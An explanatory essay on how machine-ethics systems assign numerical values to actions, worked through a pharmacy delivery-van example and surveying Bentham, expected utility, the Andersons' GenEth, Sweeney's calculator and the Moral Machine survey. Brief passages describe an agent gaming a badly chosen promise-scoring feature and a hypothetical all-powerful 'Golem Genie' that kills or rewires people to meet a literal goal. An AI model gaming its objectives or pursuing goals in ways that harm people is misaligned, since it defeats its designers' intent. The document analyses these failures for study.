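# Computing the value of an action in machine ethics: how artificial agents could weigh outcomes as people do

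## What it means to put a number on an action

Machine ethics is the study of how to build ethical decision-making into computers, robots and other automated machines. It concerns the machine's own conduct, such as what a care robot or a dispatch program does to the people around it. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025), in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, distinguish it from the neighbouring field of AI alignment. They write that machine ethicists try to embed ethical theories in AI, while alignment researchers try to make AI behave as humans intend and rely more on human feedback and consensus than on moral philosophy. In some machine ethics proposals, the designer gives the machine a rule that assigns a number to every action available to it, and the machine takes the action with the highest number.

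Suppose a pharmacy has one delivery van and time for one trip. One patient is waiting for a medicine, and without it her risk of hospital admission is 20 percentage points higher. Five other patients are waiting for routine medicines, and the pharmacy has promised each of them an on-time delivery. If the van does not come, their medicines will arrive half a day late. The van can serve the first patient (option A) or the other five (option B).

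To score the options, the designer first picks the *features*, the properties of an outcome that may affect its value. Here they are hospital admissions, half-day delays and promises. Each feature has a *weight*, which is how much one unit of it adds to or subtracts from the value. In this example, the weights are 6.0 per admission averted, 0.1 per half-day delay averted and 0.1 per promise kept. The designer also needs a *baseline*, a course of events against which to measure gains and losses. This is usually what happens if the agent does nothing, which here means the van stays put. A *value function* is any rule that gives each action or outcome a number, with higher numbers meaning better.

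The *transaction value* of an action is the gains minus the losses it brings to everyone affected, compared with the baseline. This is a working definition, because the term has no settled technical meaning in machine ethics. Writers in the field more often speak of utility or, like Génova, Moreno and González (2023) in *Machine Ethics*, of an "ethical value function" that scores each course of action so that a program can compare them.

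In general form the sum is

V(a) = Σₒ p(o) × Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ × Δₖᵢ(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over its possible outcomes, *p(o)* is the probability of each outcome, *i* runs over the people affected and *k* over the features. Δₖᵢ(o) is the change in feature *k* for person *i*, measured from the baseline, and *wₖ* is that feature's weight. To compute the action's value, we add up the weighted changes for all the people affected in each possible outcome, multiply that sum by the outcome's probability, and add the results.

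Under option A, the delivery prevents an admission with probability 0.20 and changes nothing with probability 0.80. Option B's changes are certain.

A: 0.20 × 6.0 = 1.2

B: 5 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.0

So the van goes to the first patient, but only narrowly. B is worth 1.0 whatever her risk is, and A is worth 6.0 times the added risk, so B wins if the added risk is below one sixth, or 16.7 percentage points. The options also tie, at 1.2, if the routine round has six patients, and B wins if it has seven. By adopting this sum with these weights, a designer takes a position, perhaps without noticing, on the moral question of whether small benefits to many people should be able to outweigh a serious risk to one.

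The choice of baseline matters little, at least in a sum this simple. If the designer takes the routine round as the normal course of events, B scores 0, A scores 0.2, and leaving the van in the yard scores −1.0. Every score has dropped by 1.0, so the ranking and the gaps are unchanged. But leaving the van in the yard, which was neutral, now counts as a loss. Anyone who thinks that causing a loss is worse than withholding a gain will therefore want to know which baseline is right.

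### Where the arithmetic comes from

Most parts of this sum are about three centuries old. The subtitle of the philosopher Francis Hutcheson's *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) included "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*. Hutcheson used his central formula, M = B × A, to measure a person's virtue rather than the value of an action. M is the "moment", or quantity, of public good that an agent produces, B is the agent's benevolence and A is the agent's abilities. Dividing M by A gives B, the measure of virtue, so an honest trader who does all the good he can, however little, may score as high as a general.

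Hutcheson's rule for comparing actions was closer to the modern sum. He multiplied the quantity of happiness by the number of people who enjoy it. He counted every event that would not otherwise have happened as a consequence of the action, which amounts to comparing the action with a baseline, and he wanted the probabilities computed on both sides. He did not weigh everyone equally, since the "Dignity, or moral Importance" of persons could make up for small numbers. He conceded that the exercise might at first look "extravagant and wild". By the fourth edition he had cut some of the mathematical expressions, which he had come to think useless and some readers disliked.

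Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), turned the idea into a procedure. For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Judging an act also requires considering fecundity (the chance that more of the same will follow) and purity (the chance that the opposite will not). If the act affects a community, the number of people affected, which Bentham called extent, also counts. The procedure is to add up the pleasures and pains for one person, strike a balance, repeat this for everybody else, and add up the balances. Bentham meant this as a standard to keep in view and follow as closely as possible, and did not expect anyone to work through it before every judgment.

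Bentham defended the method by arguing that people already value property this way: an estate is worth more the longer one will hold it, the surer one is of getting it and the sooner it comes. But he conceded that buyers never consider the intensity of the pleasure, because that depends on what each owner will do with the place. This seems a serious gap, because the calculation needs a unit of intensity and there is no obvious one, whereas duration can be measured in hours and certainty as a probability. The economist William Stanley Jevons nevertheless started from Bentham's first four circumstances in treating pleasure and pain as magnitudes in *The theory of political economy*.

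Mitchell Waldrop called for a theory and practice of machine ethics in *AI Magazine* in 1987. Génova and colleagues date the first theoretical groundwork, mostly utilitarian, to a workshop paper of 2004. A meeting devoted entirely to the subject followed a year later, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* appeared at the end of the decade. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, called the field "inherently interdisciplinary" and asked AI researchers and ethicists to respect each other's expertise. The utilitarian slant is probably due in part to the tools. Vishwanath and Slavkovik point out that current AI is arguably utilitarian by design, because training consists of minimising an error or maximising a reward. A value function is therefore easier to build into such a system than a theory of good character.

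### When such numbers exist

The number assigned to an action can express ordinal or cardinal value. *Ordinal* value gives only a ranking, such as A above B and B above leaving the van in the yard. The scores 1.2, 1.0 and 0 express that ranking, and 3, 2 and 1 would express it equally well. With *cardinal* value, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores also matter. If 1.2, 1.0 and 0 are cardinal scores, the step from leaving the van in the yard to B is five times the step from B to A. One can still move the zero or change the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not stretch only part of the scale.

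If the agent knows for certain what each action will bring, it only needs to rank the outcomes, but under uncertainty a ranking is not enough. Suppose the road to the first patient is bad and the van has only an 80 per cent chance of getting through, with nothing gained if it fails. On the original scores, A is now worth 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the agent chooses B. On the scores 3, 2 and 1, A is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 against 2 for B, so it chooses A. The two sets of scores rank the outcomes in the same order but lead to different choices. The calculation therefore needs cardinal values, and someone has to explain where these come from.

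John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the standard explanation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They looked at an agent's preferences among *prospects*, where a prospect is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, has four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
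- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, is exactly as good to the agent as Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise, for any Z and any *p* above zero.

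An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it had given each outcome a number and then picked the prospect with the highest probability-weighted average. Any agent that chooses this way also meets the four conditions. The numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as cardinal value requires.

The van example shows how this fills Bentham's gap. Choosing A means five late parcels and five broken promises for certain, while choosing B means a risk that the first patient ends up in hospital, with nothing else going wrong. (Her ordinary risk, which no delivery affects, drops out.) Asked how high the added risk must be before she cannot decide, the pharmacist might answer one in six. If the outcome where nobody suffers is set at 0 and a hospital admission at −6.0, the late parcels and broken promises together must be worth −1.0, which is one sixth of −6.0. This value comes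 from the pharmacist's willingness to run a risk, without any measurement of intensity. In practice, researchers fit weights statistically to many such choices.

Most of the controversy concerns continuity and independence. A pharmacist violates continuity if she refuses any added chance of an admission, however small, no matter how many more parcels would arrive on time. No finite weight describes her preferences, and the same is often true of values that people refuse to trade. Independence fails in more ordinary cases. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles in which many people violate it because they will give up a lot to turn a near-certainty into a certainty. In the van's sum, cutting one patient's risk from 20 percent to zero counts exactly as much as cutting two patients' risks from 50 percent to 40 percent each. Many people would disagree, and they are not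 obviously confused.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that whether a machine should share that attitude to risk depends on whom it stands in for. If it acts for an individual user, or for the kind of worker it replaces, it should probably not be risk neutral, because people making such choices commonly are not. The recommendation is different if it acts for the designers, distributors or regulators. In the van example, a pharmacist faces one afternoon and one patient, but a regulator who oversees ten thousand vans sees something close to the average result, for which the probability-weighted sum is a sensible guide.

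The theorem covers only one agent's preferences over whole outcomes. Splitting an outcome into features and adding their values requires the further assumption that a kept promise is worth the same 0.1 whether or not the parcel is urgent. The theorem also doesn't put two people's gains on a common scale. According to Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, machine ethics typically combines values and uncertainties, while work on value alignment tends to combine values across people, often only implicitly. The formula above combines outcomes, features and people, but the theorem by itself supports only the sum over outcomes, *o*.

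### Predicting people and instructing machines

Génova and colleagues think the whole project is misconceived, and the three difficulties they raise match the parts of the formula rather well. The designer must recognise which beings count (the sum over *i*), foresee the consequences (the probabilities) and value them (the weights). To illustrate the difficulty of valuing consequences, they imagine a child-care robot that has to weigh the pleasure of playing against that of eating a sweet, and both against health and education. They complain that programmers usually combine such things with "arbitrary coefficients". The pharmacist's answer of one in six partly meets this objection, because her coefficients follow from choices she would make and so are not arbitrary. But they are then a fact about the pharmacist, which leaves the stronger objection that we still need a reason why the van should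 do what she would do.

The same formula serves two purposes, and *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) states both as goals of a single programme: to describe human moral judgment in computational terms and to inform the engineering of ethical AI systems. The first belongs to descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe and do about right and wrong, and the second draws on normative ethics, the study of what is actually right. For example, a weight of 0.1 per kept promise can describe how much promises sway pharmacists or set how much they count in the van's decisions.

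A descriptive model fails if it mispredicts human judgments in new cases. It may fail even with the right features, because people may not judge by adding them up. Awad and colleagues list theories that base moral thinking on emotion, rules, calculations of utility or what people could agree to. In one mechanism they describe, people imagine what would happen if everyone who wanted to do the action did it, then judge the action by that result. Poor prediction is no objection to a normative value function, which may depart from human choices because those choices are biased. Suppose the pharmacy's staff have always done the routine round first because the five customers on it telephone to complain. A model fitted to the dispatch records would put a high weight on complaints and predict the staff's choices very well, but few people would want it to decide where the van goes first.

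The two can also differ on serious matters. A German commission set up in 2016 ruled out using victims' ages to decide how an automated vehicle should behave when saving one person means losing another. Research on public opinion found that people are typically willing to spare the young over the old. A descriptive model therefore needs a weight on age, while a car that follows the commission must set that weight to zero. Awad and colleagues propose addressing such conflicts with a computational version of reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they cohere. Researchers would write the principles as code or formulas, measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public, and compare the two on test cases. Where they conflict, either the principle or the intuition has to change. The proposal gives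 no rule for deciding which, and leaves that choice to "collective reflection and cooperative scientific work".

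## Listing what counts and setting the weights by hand

The most direct way to get a value function is for the designer to choose the features and set the weights. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines, some top-down, with rules written by designers, and others bottom-up, which learn from data. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit point out in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* that top-down systems have the advantage that people can read and follow their decisions. However, the designer has to foresee every way context might matter.

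### Pleasures and duties

In the mid-2000s Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built two small prototypes. One of them, named Jeremy after Jeremy Bentham, implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the greatest net pleasure. For each person an action affects, the user enters the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2, for example), its duration in days and its probability. Jeremy multiplies the three numbers, adds the products for everyone affected and picks the action with the highest total.

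Suppose a hospital admission means five very unpleasant days, and a late parcel means half a day of mild displeasure. Option A then spares the first patient 2 × 5 × 0.2 = 2.0 units of displeasure, and option B spares the other five 5 × 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so B wins and the van does the routine round. If the hospital stay lasts a week, A rises to 2.8 and wins. The promises affect the sum only through any displeasure that breaking them causes.

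The designers knew the standard objections to act utilitarianism. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) attributes two of them to the trio's 2004 paper: the theory can allow one person to be sacrificed for the greater good, and it can conflict with justice, or what people deserve. The Andersons later wrote, in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, that no single-principle theory of right action is generally accepted.

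Their other prototype, W.D., therefore follows several duties. It takes its name and its theory from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven *prima facie* duties, including keeping promises, doing good and not doing harm. Each binds us unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross didn't rank the duties and left conflicts to moral intuition about the particular case, which gives a programmer no rule to implement. W.D. uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for general logical rules to fit a set of examples. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), the program uses cases to learn when one action "supersedes" another.

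Two later systems considered only the principles of biomedical ethics. EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medication, and MedEthEx advises on medical dilemmas. MedEthEx learned, for example, that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to any harm or a severe loss of benefit. This rule is no longer a weighted sum, because a small loss of benefit never triggers the challenge and the program doesn't specify how much harm would offset a given amount of autonomy.

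GenEth extends the method to any domain. Anderson and Anderson hold that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide autonomous systems. GenEth derives those principles through a dialogue in which domain experts name the ethically relevant features and judge a set of dilemmas. The program records each action as a list of whole numbers, usually from −2 to 2, showing how far the action violates or promotes each feature. Alcaraz and colleagues give an example in which one action scores (1, −1) on preventing harm to a patient and respecting her autonomy, and the alternative scores (−1, 2). If the experts prefer the alternative, the program has evidence that a gain of three steps in autonomy can outweigh a loss of two steps in preventing harm. From many such cases, it extracts roughly the most general principle that fits them all. When the Andersons tested GenEth's principles,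 ethicists agreed with 123 of 140 judgments, or about 88 per cent.

That figure is respectable, but it measures agreement on cases that the features already describe. Five grades per feature is also coarse. In the van example, the weighted sum switches from A to B when the routine round grows from five patients to seven, whereas in GenEth nothing changes unless the experts grade seven late parcels as −2 and five as −1. The cases must also be consistent, so if two pharmacists judge the same dilemma differently, somebody has to discard one of the judgments before the program can learn anything. This means that people settle the hard disagreements outside the system.

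Alcaraz and colleagues also criticize GenEth for being "flat", meaning that it treats every consideration as the same type. In ordinary moral reasoning, some facts matter only because they change the force of other facts. If two of the five customers call to say that tomorrow is fine, they release the pharmacy from its promises to them, and those promises should drop out of the sum. B then falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Philosophers call such a fact an *undercutter*. It adds no reason for or against either trip, and a list of features with fixed weights has no natural way to represent it. Alcaraz and colleagues instead represent cases as graphs in which undercutters cancel reasons and other considerations strengthen or weaken them.

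### Sweeney's ethics calculator

Sean Sweeney has proposed an "ethics calculator" in a series of online essays. He intends it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, but the calculator's parts closely resemble those of the van's sum. In his proposal, the AGI should choose the action that maximises expected long-term value, and he defines value as usefulness in supporting life and net "positive" experiences. He lists "value builds" and "value destructions", keeping both lists as short as he can and describing everything else by combining entries. Arson, for instance, combines a violation of property rights with the destruction of property, and may add pain, lasting illness or death.

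Sweeney chose the relative weights by "feel", to match his own intuitions. He thought that only a limited range of weights would avoid obviously counterintuitive results, though he had tried the calculator on few scenarios. He put pain on a logarithmic scale, where each level counts ten times as much as the one below. A year at level seven equals the value of a life, so a year of level-four pain for a thousand people does too. He gave pain at least a thousand times the weight of comparable pleasure, and provisionally set the lives and pains of animals at a tenth of those of humans.

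One person's intuition is a narrow basis for a list of what counts. Sweeney's early scheme counted masochistic pleasure as destroying value. A reader replied that a few per cent of people, apparently sane, would disagree, and Sweeney then explained that he meant only pleasure mixed with self-loathing. The same reader suggested checking the weights against the civil damages that courts award for different harms. Sweeney had so far looked only at criminal sentences, and he did not expect his first version to match civil damages particularly well. This makes it hard to say what evidence would lead him to change a weight.

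### Baselines and double counting

Sweeney's lists ran into double counting, a problem that any hand-written value function can have. Suppose the pharmacy's designer lists "admission averted" as a gain and "admission allowed" as a loss. Option A now gains 6.0 times the added risk and option B loses the same amount, so the weight on admissions has in effect doubled to 12.0. The break-even risk falls from 16.7 percentage points to 8.3. At an added risk of 10 points, the original sum favours the routine round by 1.0 to 0.6, while the new one favours the first patient by 0.6 to 0.4. Counting every feature twice would have doubled all the gaps and left the ranking unchanged, so the error matters because it affects only some features.

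At first, Sweeney avoided this by giving inaction a baseline score of zero. Saving a life counted as a build for the person who acted, and the death that would have followed from inaction did not count as a destruction. In January 2024 he changed the method, so that inaction now has its own builds and destructions, and revised the lists so that no build is merely the absence of a destruction.

Either repair works for a plain sum, but the revised version has an advantage for anyone who thinks omissions need separate treatment. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension. Sweeney thinks that killing violates a person's rights but letting someone die does not. In the trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, he would leave the switch alone. A calculator that fixes the value of inaction at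 zero cannot record what is wrong with letting the five die.

Promises raise a similar but less obvious difficulty. The van's sum adds 0.1 for each promise kept. If it instead subtracted 0.1 for each promise broken, A would score 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and B would score 0.5. A would still lead by 0.2, so no one could tell from this afternoon's choice which rule the designer had used.

The two rules lead to different choices once the agent can make new promises. Let *q* be the probability that it will keep a new promise. If the designer scores promises kept, making the promise is worth 0.1*q*, which is positive however small *q* is, so the agent has a reason to promise anything to anyone. If the designer scores promises broken, making the promise is worth −0.1(1 − *q*), which is negative unless the agent is certain to keep it. A delivery van can never be certain of making a delivery, so it would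 do best to promise nothing.

If the agent scores both kept and broken promises, a new promise is worth 0.1(2*q* − 1), so the agent makes only those it will probably keep. But the five promises already made now count twice, so A scores 0.7, B scores 1.0, and the van goes on the routine round. Halving both weights to 0.05 restores the original gap of 0.2 in A's favour, although the agent would still score something for promising deliveries it was going to make anyway. This is a mild case of gaming a badly chosen feature, which becomes a larger problem once an agent acts on its values without supervision.

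### Limits instead of totals

Sweeney came to doubt that a total should guide decisions on its own. If his conscience had only a finite weight, his procedure would require him to torture one person whenever that brought enough happy people into existence. He also felt that he would rather lightly pinch any number of people than let one person die. His 2024 "conscience calculator" is meant to constrain an AGI while it pursues some other goal. The AGI works out several ways of reaching the goal, computes the breaches of conscience each would involve, and chooses one with no significant breach or, if there is none, the one whose breaches have the least total weight.

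Sweeney sorts the breaches into two levels, apart from some that he treats as negligible. No number of lower-level breaches can outweigh one upper-level breach, so lying for the rest of one's life is better than committing one murder. The lower level includes breaking one's word and failing to help a person avoid major pain if one does not experience that person directly. Both options in the van case therefore involve lower-level breaches, and the verdict depends on weights that Sweeney left for later work. But if the first patient is standing at the pharmacy counter in serious pain and helping her would require little sacrifice, failing to help is an upper-level breach, which avoiding any number of broken promises cannot justify.

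Sweeney defends this distinction by saying that people trust those who help whoever is in front of them. That may be true of people, but a dispatch program never has anyone in front of it. His treatment of borderline cases is also doubtful. He suggests that if we are 55 per cent confident that an hour of a certain pain counts as major, 55 per cent of its weight should go to the upper level. For a milder pain, he puts the figure at 1 per cent. But if the upper level always takes priority, even that 1 per cent outranks everything on the lower level, so the boundary is just as sharp but falls at a milder pain.

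*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) also uses limits, but sets one for each value. An agent scores each possible fact about the world on every value it holds, and a fact is acceptable if none of its scores falls below the threshold for that value. In the paper's example, the thresholds are 1 for value Q and 2 for value P. A fact that scores 1 on Q and 3 on P passes, but one that scores 2 on Q and 1 on P fails, because no surplus on Q can make up for a shortfall on P. Wyner and colleagues call this *satisficing* consequentialism, which requires consequences to be good enough rather than the best possible.

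They build the filter into STRIPS, a planning system from 1971 that describes an action by the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The agent may use an action only if every fact it makes true is acceptable. In one example, the agent's goal is to make p4 true, and the designers add an action that makes both p4 and the unacceptable fact p1 true. Ordinary STRIPS would accept plans that use this action, but the filtered version rules them out. The filter does not stop unacceptable facts that were true at the start from persisting, although an optional stricter rule requires each action to remove any unacceptable facts that are true when it begins.

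Suppose that "five parcels are late" falls below the pharmacy's threshold for reliability. The filter blocks option A if the designer describes the lateness as something A makes true, but allows A if the designer describes it as part of the existing situation, which A leaves unchanged. The choice of baseline hardly mattered in the sum, but here it can decide the verdict. The filter also cannot rank the actions that pass, and Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between them to future work. A fact that nobody has scored on a value automatically passes on that value. Their program reproduces the toy examples correctly, which shows that the logic runs but not whether a pharmacist would accept its verdicts.

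### Whether human values are too complex to list

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that nobody can yet specify what people value well enough to hand it to a very powerful machine. They imagine an all-powerful "Golem Genie" that takes any consistent moral theory we give it and enforces it throughout the universe, exactly as worded. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that each repeat the most pleasant experience possible. If told to minimise human suffering, it kills everyone painlessly. If told to satisfy desires, its easiest method may be to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

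Muehlhauser and Helm also cite evidence from psychology and neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed them the one they had chosen so that they could explain why. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, citing, for example, a smile when they had picked a solemn face. Studies of the brain suggest that habit and deliberate planning produce separate valuations, and that value usually depends on a shifting reference point. From this evidence, Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify".

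How much this matters for the hand-written systems depends on their purpose, and a rough list may be good enough for a narrow job. The genie's worst results require power as well as literalness, and a program that can only send one van to one of two places cannot rewire anyone. Muehlhauser and Helm also concede that they have not tested every theory, and they leave out Ross's *prima facie* duties, the basis of W.D. and GenEth.

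Applying the weights literally is a problem even for a van, however. The weight of 0.1 per half-day delay treats all five routine medicines alike. If one of them turns out to be an epilepsy drug and the customer has taken her last tablet, a pharmacist would notice and change the plan, but the calculation would still count each half-day of delay as 0.1. The Andersons accept that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine". A designer working in a narrower domain has fewer things to remember, but still has to remember them all.

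The photograph experiment seems to me the more damaging part of the case, at least for weights that a designer sets by feel.

Setting such weights means reporting one's own values, and those men were confidently wrong about theirs. GenEth is less exposed to this error because it relies partly on verdicts about cases, although its experts still have to say which features matter. Muehlhauser and Helm's alternative is extrapolation, in which the machine follows the values that people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have. They admit that nobody knows which procedure would compute these values, whose values should go into it or how far the results would converge, so designers cannot use it yet.

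### Whether the designer's choices settle the verdict

Another objection is that, even if the list is adequate, it is unclear what the calculation adds. Its proponents argue that to implement an ethical theory, a designer must make choices that the theory does not dictate, and that those choices fix the output in advance. They call this the *moral prior problem*.

They illustrate it with Thoma's example of a rescue centre. Its one ambulance can go to an accident where it is certain to save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three. The critics vary the number of people at the second accident, *x*, and the chance of saving them, *p*. A program that maximises the expected number of lives saved chooses the second accident whenever *p* is greater than 1/*x*. If the second accident involves a city bus with 30 people on board, a 5 per cent chance is enough. The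 critics simulated runs of 1,125 such choices, and always going to the bus saved fewer people than always saving the one person in only 0.34 per cent of the runs. They find it counterintuitive to abandon someone for a rescue that will almost certainly fail. But going to the bus saves 1.5 people on average instead of one, and many people would think the program right.

Their results about code are harder to dismiss. Suppose the programmer does not know *p* and has the program draw it at random from an interval whose two ends are also random. If the program draws the lower end first, *p* averages 0.625. If it draws the upper end first, *p* averages 0.375. With two people at the second accident, the threshold is one half, so the order of two lines of code determines where the ambulance goes, though no programmer would think of choosing that order as an ethical decision.

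One reply is that an average chance of success is a factual claim, which can be checked against rescue records. An explicit sum also shows where such errors matter. The decision about the van changes at an added risk of 16.7 points, and the estimate is 20, so if the estimate could be off by four points, the pharmacy should improve it before anyone argues about the weights. A pharmacist who decides without a program also has priors, which she may never have stated.

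This reply works less well for choices that no record can check. In a preliminary formula, Sweeney sets the weight of a person's right to life at

1,000,000 × (1 − *hc*) / (1 + 9,999*h*)

where *h* is how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and *c* is how far that is the person's own fault. Someone in no danger has a weight of 1,000,000, and someone in full danger through no fault of their own has a weight of 100. Those endpoints express a moral view that one can at least debate. But the shape of the formula means that a blameless person who is only 1 per cent in harm's way has a weight of about 9,900, a drop of 99 per cent, and Sweeney has not yet worked out how to assign *h*.

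Alcaraz and colleagues found something similar in artificial cases with five options each, where they had generated the right answers from known weights. They kept the structure of each case, meaning which considerations counted for or against which option and which ones modified others, but replaced all the weights with the same number. The model still identified the permissible options in 62 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the formula for combining weights, compared with 90 to 95 per cent when the weights were learned. If the same is true of real cases, a designer who leaves the weights to a learning program still determines most of the verdicts by drawing up the list.

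## Choosing which human judgments to learn from

A designer who distrusts their own judgment about the weights can try to learn them from other people. The pharmacy could study its dispatch records, survey the public, or ask a panel of pharmacists or ethicists. It could also try to work out what these people would say if they knew more and were less biased. These methods can produce quite different weights, so the designer needs a reason to prefer one before fitting the weights.

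### Records, surveys and experts

The argument for learning from observed behaviour is that people have to live with the consequences of what they do, but not of how they answer a survey. Behaviour is hard to interpret, though. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer in text, but it begins with the problems economists face in inferring from behaviour how much people value a longer life. Dangerous jobs pay more, but they also differ from safe jobs in other ways, so the extra pay does not reflect the risk alone, and the people who take such jobs are not typical. Someone can also believe that life is priceless and still forget to fasten a seat belt. The pharmacy's dispatch records have a similar weakness if they mostly reflect which customers complain.

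In a survey, a researcher can change one feature of a case and keep the rest the same, which almost never happens in real dispatching. The researcher can also ask what should happen, instead of what the respondent would do.

Experts know more of the relevant facts, and the Andersons relied on ethicists for GenEth. But *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites research suggesting that professional ethicists' moral intuitions are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) adds that a committee of experts often has different values from the community it serves, and that the public has some right to a say because it pays for public hospitals. Most kidney exchanges allocate organs by medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time, but many people surveyed by Sinnott-Armstrong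 and Skorburg's team also wanted to consider patients' dependents, violent crimes and any misbehaviour that caused their disease.

It probably helps to separate an expert's factual judgments from her moral ones. A pharmacist is the right person to say whether the first patient's added risk is 20 percentage points, but it is much less clear that her training makes her a better judge of how much five broken promises matter.

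### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online platform where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment* that the platform gathered about 40 million decisions in ten languages from millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors judged the dilemmas in sets of thirteen. One was entirely random. The platform generated the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, with two focusing on each of the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number. The dilemmas also varied whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The researchers could therefore estimate how much one attribute mattered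 across many combinations of the others.

They found nine preferences. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* gives them in decreasing order of strength:

1. humans over animals
2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the elderly
4. people obeying the law over people breaking it
5. high social status over low
6. people of healthy weight over overweight people
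7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. staying on course over swerving

People worldwide shared these preferences, but to different degrees, and the researchers sorted countries into three clusters. The Western cluster (broadly North America, Europe and the Commonwealth) had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. The Eastern cluster (mostly Asian countries) cared less about sparing the young and more about sparing the law-abiding. The Southern cluster (Central and South America and territories once under French leadership) had stronger preferences for sparing women, the young, the fit and people of high status, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over animals. Respondents in poorer countries were more lenient towards jaywalkers, and those in countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to status.

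In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The pattern of preferences was the same in every country, but the strength of those preferences varied considerably.

A value function has to specify how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as which is worse. Everybody may agree that a late delivery is bad and a hospital admission is worse. With the original weights, an admission is 30 times as bad as a late parcel and the broken promise that comes with it, so the van goes to the first patient. If an admission were only 20 times as bad, the van would do the routine round. A survey in which everyone agrees on the ranking may therefore not settle where the van should go. Researchers have nevertheless fitted models to the Moral Machine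 data, and some have tried to merge the respondents' preferences into a single verdict.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) object that people appeared to want lives treated unequally because the format forced them to choose between two deaths, and that they answered differently when the format changed. Suppose 80 out of 100 respondents think a car should ignore age, but choose to save the younger person when they have to pick one. If the other 20 split evenly, 90 of the 100 choices favour the young. A model fitted to those choices would give age a heavy weight, even though most respondents wanted the car to ignore it. Sinnott-Armstrong's team partly avoids this problem in its kidney surveys by letting people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient.

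LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, object to using the results as a benchmark for ethical AI. A benchmark is a dataset with an agreed measure of performance, and scoring a system's answers requires knowing which ones are correct. Philosophers use moral dilemmas for nearly the opposite purpose, as finely balanced cases that show where theories and intuitions diverge. In the trolley problem, for example, most people would divert the trolley but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it, although both actions would sacrifice one person to save five. A researcher who treats the popular answer as correct has to assume that ethics has objective answers and that the majority has found them. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to speak of "values" rather than "ethics", because the word naturally raises the question of whose values they are.

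This seems right, but it does not undermine the Moral Machine as a study of opinion. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with written surveys of traffic dilemmas, takes a moderate position. Such studies are not a blueprint for self-driving cars, but they can show where intuition conflicts with theory or regulation and supply initial numbers for formal models.

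### Correcting judgments for error

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg start with a surgeon who told them about being called at three in the morning. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was half asleep, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to know what he would have decided without these handicaps.

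Their precedent is an argument by the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who held that people would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Later research supported him, they report, so it may be possible to estimate what people would think under better conditions. They propose the following procedure for kidneys:

1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
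2. Edit the answers by clarifying vague ones, merging duplicates and adding features from moral theories that respondents may have overlooked.
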